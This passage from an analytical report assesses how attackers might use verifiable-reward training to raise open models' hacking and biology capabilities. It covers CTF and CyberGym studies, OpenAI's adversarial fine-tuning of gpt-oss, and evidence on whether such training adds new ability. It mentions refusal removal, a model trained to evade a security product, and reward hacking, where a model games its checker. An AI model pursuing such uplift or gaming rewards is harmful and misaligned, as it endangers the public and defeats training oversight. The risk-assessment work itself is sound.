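| Both reinforcement stages | 8 | 6 |

The full training raised the model's AutoPenBench score from 3.0% to 24.2% and its Cybench score from 7.5% to 15.0%. The AutoPenBench result is quite impressive for a small model. It is level with the results of some well-known commercial models of the time, since GPT-4o solved seven of the exercises and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine. The Cybench gain is only three exercises and could easily be due to chance.

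The first stage needed expert answers to imitate, so the full result doesn't show what an attacker could do with only a verifier. The version trained only on live CTFs is a better guide. It solved two more AutoPenBench exercises and one more Cybench exercise than the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs brought no gain, unlike the Princeton team's training on 33 of the model's own successes.

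Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), three researchers at Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary, used even less hardware. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter open model on one A100, an older processor than the H100. They solved the shortage of training tasks by writing software that generated 5,000 cryptography puzzles with random details and known answers. They checked another 50 puzzles by hand for testing.

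The researchers report that pass@8 on unseen puzzles rose from 0.35 to 0.88. The exact size of the gain is unclear, because elsewhere in the paper the untrained model scores only 0.10 on the 50 test puzzles with the same kind of tools, and the researchers describe a gain of 0.80 on the easy ones. The improvement is large by all these figures, and some of it carried over to other CTFs and to a multiple-choice cryptography test.

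The puzzles were mostly far from real codebreaking, however. Muzsai and colleagues trained the model only on the easy ones, which include ciphers that a person can solve by hand within minutes. When they tried including harder puzzles, the model rarely found an answer and instead learned to collect the smaller rewards for well-formed output. On the easy puzzles, its success rate rose gradually from 10% to 30% during training.

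### Near-perfect results on a narrow task

The strongest university result of 2026 for RLVR on a complete hacking task comes from TU Wien in Austria. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with only 4 billion parameters on Linux privilege escalation. In this task, an intruder with an ordinary user's access to a computer tries to gain full control of it. They wanted a model that security teams could run on their own machines, without sending sensitive data to an AI company.

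They tested the model on 12 scenarios, with ten runs of each. Each run allowed up to 20 rounds, each made up of one response from the model and the commands it issued. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a larger open model raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. The supervised stage brought the larger gain, but reinforcement learning cut the remaining failures by about two thirds, from 25 runs to eight.

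Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger closed model, succeeded in every run. But when each model had only five rounds, the small model succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude in 66.7%. Normann and colleagues estimate that each success cost 83 times less with their model, and that the savings would cover the cost of training after about 700 successes. Their model also outperformed every other model they tested that fits on a single consumer graphics card, including one with 31 billion parameters.

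The researchers took unusual care to prevent the model from memorising answers. They generated the practice scenarios automatically and excluded the test scenarios' passwords, file locations and other details. Ten of the 12 test scenarios still involved types of weakness that the model had practised on. Of the other two, one had no direct counterpart in training, and the other involved a type that the researchers had deliberately withheld.

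All eight failures occurred in the scenario of the withheld type, where the trained model succeeded in only two of ten runs. It succeeded in all 110 runs on the other scenarios. One scenario is too few to measure how well the skill transfers, but the result suggests that the overall score of 93.3% mainly reflects performance on familiar kinds of weakness. Skill with familiar weaknesses may be enough for an attacker, because the test covers ones that standard courses teach and professionals routinely look for. However, the model could start each run from a fresh copy of the system, and the score counted only whether it gained control, regardless of any alarms it might have set off on a monitored network.

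Researchers in this field often report high scores on tests they built for their own systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which covers 81 papers, found that some systems score above 70% on such tests but below 30% on tests that many groups share. CTF solutions are also often public. In one comparison that the survey describes, researchers found 71 cases in which an agent had recalled the hidden string from its training data. Excluding these cases lowered the average success rate by 29%. The survey also reports that reinforcement learning for hacking is limited in practice because successful attacks are rare, so a model needs many attempts, and resetting the target after each one takes substantial resources.

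### Reproducing flaws in real software

CyberGym, a shared test that comes closer to real targets, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the usual version, a model receives the software's code and a short description of a flaw, and has to create an input that triggers it. The input must crash the flawed version of the software but not the repaired one, which a computer can check.

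In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), from universities in Singapore and China, improved performance on this test by training an open model with 35 billion parameters to write short plans. Other models carried out the plans without further training. The planner went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on 260 tasks. One pass through those tasks took 4,160 runs, which would cost roughly $1,400 at the prices the researchers assume, excluding the cost of training the planner.

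They then tested the system on 200 other CyberGym tasks, with up to eight attempts at each. For comparison, they ran the same models without a planner, both with eight separate attempts and with a method that passed on lessons from each failure to the next attempt:

| Model carrying out the plans | Separate attempts, no planner | Lessons passed on, no planner | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
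|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |

The trained planner beat the untrained one by 12 to 15 percentage points. It beat the best method without a planner by only 4 to 7.5 points, and the researchers' margins of error overlap for all three models. Retries made a much larger difference. Without a planner or lessons from failure, GPT-5.5 solved 23.5% of the tasks in one attempt and 63.0% when given eight separate attempts. This fits the Princeton finding that an attacker who can retry may gain more from using the attempts well than from training.

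Du and colleagues trained the planner only on runs by GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the three models, but it also improved the results of the two stronger ones. This could matter for misuse because a small team may be able to train a modest open model and use it to direct a stronger model that it can't afford to train, or whose weights it doesn't have. If the stronger model is closed, its provider could still detect and stop the activity.

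Other teams have used automatic checks to select training examples, as the Princeton team did on a far smaller scale, and then tested the trained models on CyberGym. *CyberFactory* (2026) trained an open-weight model on a teacher model's successful runs, and the trained model solved 58.1% of tasks in a single attempt of up to an hour. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), by an independent team of seven, used supervised fine-tuning to train an open-weight model on runs that had passed an execution check. The team reported a score of 63.24% in September 2026, tenth on the CyberGym leaderboard. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which are based on up to eight shorter attempts on a subset of the tasks. But they show that a small team can get strong results from a verifier without reinforcement learning.

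A model that succeeds on CyberGym still hasn't produced a usable attack. The flaws are already known and repaired, the model receives a description of what to look for, and a crash doesn't give an attacker control of a computer. A harder version called CyberGym-E2E requires a model to find the flaw, trigger it and write a repair. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports a 7.6% success rate for the whole sequence, compared with 82.3% for the repair alone, and identifies finding the flaw as the main obstacle. The 7.6% figure is for general models without this kind of special training, and the strongest of them can already find new flaws in real software, as Anthropic's work on Firefox showed.

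## What happened when OpenAI tried to make its own open model dangerous?

OpenAI had far greater resources than any of these small teams. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons. They trained a separate version for each purpose and released neither. They later presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

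Developers had usually estimated the harm from an open release by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the model as released, and an attacker can change it. How dangerous an attacker could make the model also mattered for OpenAI's upcoming decision on whether to release gpt-oss. The company had delayed the model in July 2025 to do more safety testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

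OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a danger level called "High". A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues tested whether further training could raise gpt-oss to High in biology or hacking. They mainly compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it was presumably below High too.

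### A well-funded attacker

The study assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Even $1 million would be more than 600 times what Avery spent on computing. However, this attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they have a reason to start from OpenAI's.

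Wallace and colleagues played the attacker using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have anything as good. If OpenAI's staff could get only a small improvement from a set of training tasks, most outsiders would probably not get much more from the same set, though an attacker with better tasks might.

The study's assumptions also leave out a less obvious route. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, points out in its review of the study that a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. An attacker could start from that version and benefit from the start-up's data and computing for free.

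### Hacking skill barely improved

For the hacking version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, including high-school and university challenges and some with no stated level. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could use security tools and browse the web, but they blocked sites that contained solutions.

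The training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI's scoring method may hide part of the improvement. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A challenge that the model solves in only two of 16 attempts already scores 95% (1 − C(14, 12) ÷ C(16, 12)). If training had made the model solve that challenge every time, its score would have risen by only five points. Pass@12 is therefore a poor way to detect gains in reliability, which matter to an attacker who has only one attempt.

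The other test used five simulated networks, four rated easy and one medium, in which the model had to plan an operation and carry out several connected steps. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", whereas OpenAI's model card reports no successes even with hints. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which might explain the discrepancy. There were no human scores for comparison, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could complete all five networks and most of the CTFs.

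Despite OpenAI's considerable expertise, its attempt achieved little. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model never refused the hacking tasks. The browser hardly helped either. Even after training, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the failures the researchers saw were in general agentic ability, meaning the ability to work through a long task with tools, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misread tool output, made too little use of hints, and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills before the experiment, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a few hundred more security exercises made little difference.

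OpenAI also tried other methods, but none added more than four percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs brought no improvement, although it had almost doubled the success rate of the small model at TU Wien. Having the model propose several next steps and choose the best one helped only a little.

### An estimated 367 attempts

An attacker could also leave the model as it is and retry. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to its existing scores:

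pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, they are fully independent and this is the ordinary formula for pass@k. If α is lower, each further attempt adds less, because a model that has failed at a challenge tends to fail at it again for the same reason. With an α of 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones.

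The researchers estimated 367 attempts, using a method they call naive, and the exact figure deserves little trust. OpenAI's standard test used 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 is probably a long extrapolation, and a small change in the curve could change the estimate a lot.

Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts when working privately, such as when searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden. Even though it is rough, the estimate is therefore reassuring about intrusions into defended networks, but much less so about exploit development.

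### Biology scores rose, mostly for other reasons

The biology version improved much more. Wallace and colleagues trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialised biology questions, and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. They attribute most of its improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals, and the rest to greater skill in biology.

Refusals had the largest effect on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, where the released model had scored 0.0. The fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Much of that increase came from skill that gpt-oss already had.

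The researchers tried especially hard to improve the model at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at this skill. They added training material aimed at it, but the model still didn't match the experts. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, they also asked the model each question many times and took its most common answer, but this didn't raise its score.

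They compared the fine-tuned model with human experts, o3 and three open models, namely an updated DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for one strong expert | Between the two | About level | About level with Kimi K2 |
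| Mistakes in published procedures | 54%, or 42% for the median expert | Below both | Below | Slightly above R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below | Above all three |

A "strong" expert here is one at the 80th percentile of test-takers. The choice of comparison matters because, in the second row, the same model beats most individual experts but not their combined judgement.

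SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with a browser. However, OpenAI's model card reports that SecureBio still considered the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

None of the tests measured results in a laboratory. The multiple-choice tests had answer keys, and other language models graded some of the written answers. Most of the questions were harmless and stood in for steps that might hold back someone making a weapon. High scores are therefore poor evidence of laboratory skill. The low scores on finding planted errors in written procedures are probably more informative, because a model that can't find them may not be much help when a real experiment fails. The model also couldn't examine a photograph of a failed experiment,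 because gpt-oss handles only text.

Before the original training of gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, their biology scores were similar. This may mean that an attacker couldn't gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on the missing material. But the researchers didn't try this, and they list it among the methods that might have produced a more dangerous model.

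### How OpenAI interpreted the results

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that neither version had reached High. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models, but found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. In the ICLR version, they called the net new harm from the release "limited".

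Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that they had not fine-tuned, most of which had no browser. This exaggerates any lead that gpt-oss had, which strengthens the case that its release added little. But it also means that nobody measured how dangerous the other models could become with the same training, even though anyone could already download them.

The comparison with o3 is also open to question. OpenAI kept control over how o3 was used but gave up that control for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. On that view, a model that scores below o3 could still be unsafe to publish. Biology was also closer to OpenAI's High threshold than hacking was. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun to treat a newer closed system, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

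### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. They received an early draft, details of the training data and preliminary results from a fine-tuned o4-mini, and could question the researchers. At OpenAI's request, METR suggested only improvements that the company could make within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

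METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. Some of the changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI corrected the test of mistakes in published procedures, which had been giving scores that were too high, and retested all the models.

o3 had beaten the expert mark on the three other biology tests that METR considered, so the judgement that a model was below High might depend heavily on this one test. METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would make it classify a model as High, and to justify those criteria.

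This is the one urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. In the model card, OpenAI gives some expert scores as rough indicators but doesn't explain how it combines them into a decision. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss fell short of experts on particular tests, but not how close it came to High or what result would have stopped the release.

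METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. METR says this didn't change its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, though, METR removed from its discussion of these criteria a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

### What stronger training might have found

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge limitations that could make their study underestimate what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills. For example, they had plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by having several agents divide up the work. Some of the margins of error are several percentage points wide, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement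 in hacking.

The study also measured broad ability, so it doesn't show how much training could improve a model at one narrow task. A specialist model like Avery's could become much better at evading a particular security product without doing noticeably better on professional CTFs. OpenAI's results don't contradict the larger improvements small teams had reported on narrow tasks.

I would add one more reason for caution, which is that OpenAI wanted to release the model.

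### A result about an August 2025 model

The hacking result is outdated. Wallace and colleagues attributed it mainly to weak general agentic ability, which has since improved greatly in open models. In December, Amazon (2026) published a comparison of current models alongside its own open-weight model, Ergo. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3, while GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model much newer than o3, scored 13.1. But open models remain far behind on the longest tasks. On Amazon's own test of these, Ergo scored 20.5 and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

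A current open model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that held gpt-oss back, so training on the same 264 challenges might now produce a different result. Training on them might also add little again if the model had already learned most of what they teach, and only a new test could show which is true. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High.

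Tse and colleagues say this kind of test, worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning, is necessary before an open release. The UK AISI also recommends giving auditors full access to a model so that they can estimate the harm it could do after modification.

Few other developers have published similar examples, and none found so far is as detailed as OpenAI's. The clearest is from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that released its open model Inkling in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists adversarial fine-tuning among the company's safety tests. The company also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested for dangerous skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed.

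According to NVIDIA's documentation for Inkling, the evaluations included versions with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Testing those versions measures abilities the model already has, whereas OpenAI also tried to increase its model's capabilities through training.

Z.AI took a different precaution with its open model GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access, and that the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In describing the release, they don't mention any attempt to train the model towards harm. The Centre for Future Generations notes that developers still decide for themselves whether to release a model, without shared standards. When it wrote this, people had already published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss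 with the refusals removed.

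## Why does the training help so much in some cases and so little in others?

The team at TU Wien trained a small model to succeed at one kind of break-in in more than nine out of ten runs, and Avery's small model learned to get some of its malware past a commercial product. OpenAI had far more computing power and a much stronger model, but barely improved the model's hacking scores.

Four differences between the projects might explain this. The small teams' models may have had more room to improve, and their tasks were narrower. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in related skills and measured success differently. No experiment has separated the effects of all four, but there is some evidence on each.

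### Room to improve, and a first success

A model that nearly always solves a task can't get much better at it. A model that never solves it can't improve either, because under a yes-or-no reward a group of attempts teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. Suppose a model solves a harmless puzzle with probability p and makes 16 independent attempts. Subtracting the chance that all 16 fail and the chance that all 16 succeed gives:

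chance of a useful group = 1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

| How often the model solves the puzzle | Groups with at least one success | Useful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 81% |
| 1 in 2 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 99 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 15% |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce each useful group, while one that succeeds once in ten needs about 20, and so roughly 50 times less computing. In line with this, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that for a fixed number of attempts, medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results in all three settings tested.

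Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the need for a first success directly. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so doing both in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The models learned each operation almost perfectly. Qu then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles that combined two to four operations. Some versions had first seen 100 or 300 worked combinations. These are the first-attempt success rates for two of the models:

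| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after | Gemma-3-1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Also 100 worked combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Also 300 worked combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also stayed at zero when it had practised only single operations. Qu checked the training logs for Gemma, which seems to be an exception, and found that the model had solved six of the 2,000 training puzzles at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were enough to get the training started. The Gemma version that began at 96%, however, gained only three points from the same procedure.

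The experiment used toy puzzles and very small models, but it shows how much the starting point matters. It also shows that a model can have every component skill and still learn nothing if it never combines them successfully.

A trainer can sometimes get past this obstacle by giving the model some help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a little guidance from a teacher on problems where every attempt had failed. The model then solved some of these problems often enough for reinforcement learning to take over. Avery's supervised stage may have helped in a similar way.

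Partial credit can help too. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Rewarding only exactly correct answers gave the worst results, even when the test counted only exactly correct answers.

This may explain part of OpenAI's result. Wallace and colleagues note that gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, which were part of its training set. In many groups of attempts at those challenges, every attempt probably succeeded, so the model learned nothing from them. But gpt-oss still failed many professional challenges, so lack of room to improve can't be the reason.

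### Narrow tasks and earlier training

OpenAI spread its training challenges over cryptography, forensics, web applications and several other fields, so the model got limited practice in each. The TU Wien team trained its model on a single task, and the model's remaining failures were all on a type of weakness it had not practised.

Training on a broad set of tasks can still produce large gains. Du and colleagues trained their planner on about as many tasks as OpenAI used, from a varied collection of software projects, and it clearly beat the untrained planner. But every task was to trigger a known flaw from a description. A model may therefore be able to reuse more of what it learns when it practices one kind of problem on many targets than when it practices many kinds of problem.

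Wallace and colleagues favour the explanation that earlier training in general skills left gpt-oss with little to gain from a few hundred more exercises. Qu's result for the Gemma version that began at 96% is consistent with this, although gpt-oss scored far below that on professional challenges.

If this is the main reason, a small gain from malicious training isn't very reassuring. It could mean that the developer's training had already taught the model most of the skill, so an attacker gets it just by downloading the model. As developers train open models more heavily for programming and other long tasks, an attacker's own training might add less even as the resulting model becomes more dangerous.

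### One training run, two opposite results

OpenAI reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which can hide a large gain in reliability. A harmless project by the programmer Nikola Balić shows how much this choice can matter. Balić (2026), in *Trained Qwen to Write Clojure Better Than GPT-5.4 (Kinda)*, describes training an open model with 8 billion parameters to write code in Clojure, a programming language. The verifier checked the code's syntax and style and ran tests on it. Balić held back 111 tasks for evaluation:

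| Training | Success on the first attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.8% | 72.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning, pass or fail | 42.3% | 72.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning, partial credit | 48.6% | 64.0% |

Training with partial credit clearly improved the model by the first measure but made it worse by the second. Balić thinks the model became better at finding one route to an answer and lost some of the alternatives. The drop from 72.1% to 64.0% is only nine of 111 tasks, so some of it could be chance, but a larger model showed the same pattern.

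OpenAI's choice of measure may therefore have made its training look less effective than it was. But that can't fully explain the difference, because Muzsai and colleagues also measured success over eight attempts and still reported a large gain on their cryptography puzzles.

OpenAI's gain was probably small mostly because it had already trained gpt-oss, and partly because the measure missed some of the improvement. The small teams did well because they chose narrow tasks that their models could sometimes complete but still had much to learn about. Only the effect of the starting point has been tested in a controlled way, so how much weight to give the other explanations is a judgement.

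### Does RLVR create new ability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for the second view. It compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

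They also tracked a model during training. Its first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell. A model can reach a right answer by luck if it tries often enough, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to especially hard problems. In one set, the starting model had correctly answered 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning.

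Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce before training. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, can teach it to solve new problems. Their findings covered the methods of the time, and they suggested that longer training or more interaction with an environment might change the result.

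The 2025 paper on ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that longer training makes a difference. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), the ProRL paper's explanation was that other studies often stopped after a few hundred training steps, before the models had time to explore. The ProRL paper said that after much longer training, a model could solve some problems that its starting version failed even with extensive sampling.

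*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the ProRL models on school-level mathematics problems that small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The model that ProRL training started from had failed 115 of these problems. Two released ProRL versions, given 1,024 attempts per problem, solved nine and 11 of the 115, or about 8% and 10%.

Even some of those successes might not reflect new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. Another model, whose training encouraged more varied attempts, solved 21 of the 99 problems (21%) that its starting version had failed. Two distilled models solved 59% and 66% of the problems their starting versions had failed. The comparison is rough because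 the models had different starting versions and training, but learning from a stronger model seems to have extended the distilled models' abilities much further.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the best evidence for new ability in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained an open model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits. They had taught it to remove one component at a time, but limited the length of its answers so that a step-by-step solution to the harder circuits wouldn't fit. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved these circuits even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four rising levels of difficulty.

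The model did this by learning valid shortcuts, some of which generalised. One shortcut simplifies "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. The training never demonstrated or required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly on seven of nine circuits. Improved reliability alone doesn't easily explain this. However, the circuits were hard because of the length limit, and without it the starting model could probably have solved many of them one step at a time.

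In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to hacking, in which a model uses a tool over several rounds and each result affects the next step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that needed two linked searches. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 test questions, up from 77 before training.

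The evidence is thin for the paper's claim that this is genuine expansion. After training, the model solved five questions it hadn't solved before and failed one it had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The model's first-attempt success also fell from 36.3% to 33.5%.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that in arithmetic, RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appeared only during training.

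Qu argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect depends on what the starting model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the two accounts could be compatible, because RLVR could improve small steps that a model can sometimes perform and so let it produce long solutions that it couldn't produce before.

When training makes a model more reliable at each step of a long task, the result can look like a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, so a researcher who ran the model 1,000 times would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task. If practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task 36% of the time.

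### What each answer would mean for an attacker

If RLVR only improves reliability, training would mainly save time and computing costs for an attacker who can easily retry. It would matter much more to an attacker with one chance, because raising the success rate from 10% to 60% could make an attack worth trying. Developers could also estimate the worst case fairly well before release by giving the model a very large number of attempts without the extra training.

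If RLVR adds new ability, that test would miss part of the danger. A developer would have to do the training, as OpenAI did, to find out what an attacker might achieve.

The evidence so far suggests that RLVR can extend a model somewhat beyond what it could do before, mostly by combining and strengthening skills it already has. These experiments give no evidence that a verifier alone can lead a model to a skill if the model never earns any reward. The distinction between new and existing skills also matters less in practice for long tasks, since few attackers could run 27,000 attempts at an operation that takes an hour.

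### Passing the test and failing in use

A flawed verifier can waste all of this effort because it allows reward hacking, and the attacker may not notice until the tool fails.

Abdulsalam and colleagues documented a harmless case in a second experiment, which used puzzles about strings of letters. The model had to reduce a string to one particular letter by following fixed replacement rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The verifier checked the layout and the final letter but not whether each replacement followed the rules, so a solution with an illegal step in the middle could earn the full reward.

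How much this mattered depended on the training method. When the researchers trained a model to copy its own successful attempts, it learned many illegal steps along with the useful ones. Illegal steps were rarer with reinforcement learning, because they also appeared often in failed attempts, which the training discouraged. Several small teams trained hacking models to copy successful runs, so their methods might be more prone to this problem.

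Reinforcement learning offers no such protection when a trick reliably earns the reward. On the harder cryptography puzzles, the model that Muzsai and colleagues trained ended up collecting only the small rewards for well-formed output. OpenAI blocked websites with solutions to its hacking challenges because a model that looks up the hidden string passes the check without hacking anything.

A verifier can also reject good work. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven common ways that programs for checking mathematics answers go wrong. For example, a checker might expect "3, 4, 5" and reject "5, 3, 4" even when the order doesn't matter. Training a model with this checker would discourage correct solutions.

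These mistakes waste an attacker's computing time. An attacker who used a broken file on a real target, such as one of those produced in the 2018 malware experiment, could also reveal the attack and gain nothing. Avoiding this takes extra checks and people who understand the task well enough to see what the first check missed. The problem is smaller for exploits, because running one on a copy of the target program tests most of what matters.

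### Whether a specialist's skill carries over

A specialist model is more useful to an attacker if it works on targets it never trained on. Harmless specialists often work on new tasks that resemble the ones they trained on. Researchers trained the small search model on one collection of questions and tested it on seven, six of them new to it. Its average share of exactly correct answers rose from 9% to between 27% and 31% in the main comparison. Wei and colleagues also found that training on 33 successful runs helped with similar security exercises.

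The benefit shrinks quickly as tasks become less like the ones used in training. Zhai and colleagues found that training a model to search had no effect on its mathematics. It could solve 84 of 100 problems both before and after. The TU Wien model's failures on the withheld type of weakness fit the same pattern.

New versions of a security product are a harder test for malware. None of the small teams trained a model against one version and then tested it against the next, so their results don't show how much of a specialist model's success would carry over.

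An attacker could also train the model again after an update, and the table of useful groups gives an idea of how hard that would be. If the model still succeeded once in 100 tries, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and training could resume. If it never succeeded, the attacker would need new examples or another source of partial credit. Loss of variety could make complete failure more likely, since a model that has settled on one approach has fewer alternatives when a vendor blocks it.

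A specialized model also becomes outdated when better general models appear. Balić trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter open model on the same Clojure examples. With supervised fine-tuning alone, it solved 52.3% of tasks on the first attempt, more than the smaller model did after either kind of reinforcement learning. An attacker may therefore gain more by waiting for a stronger open model than by continuing to train an old one.

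## What compute, skill and data would an attacker need?

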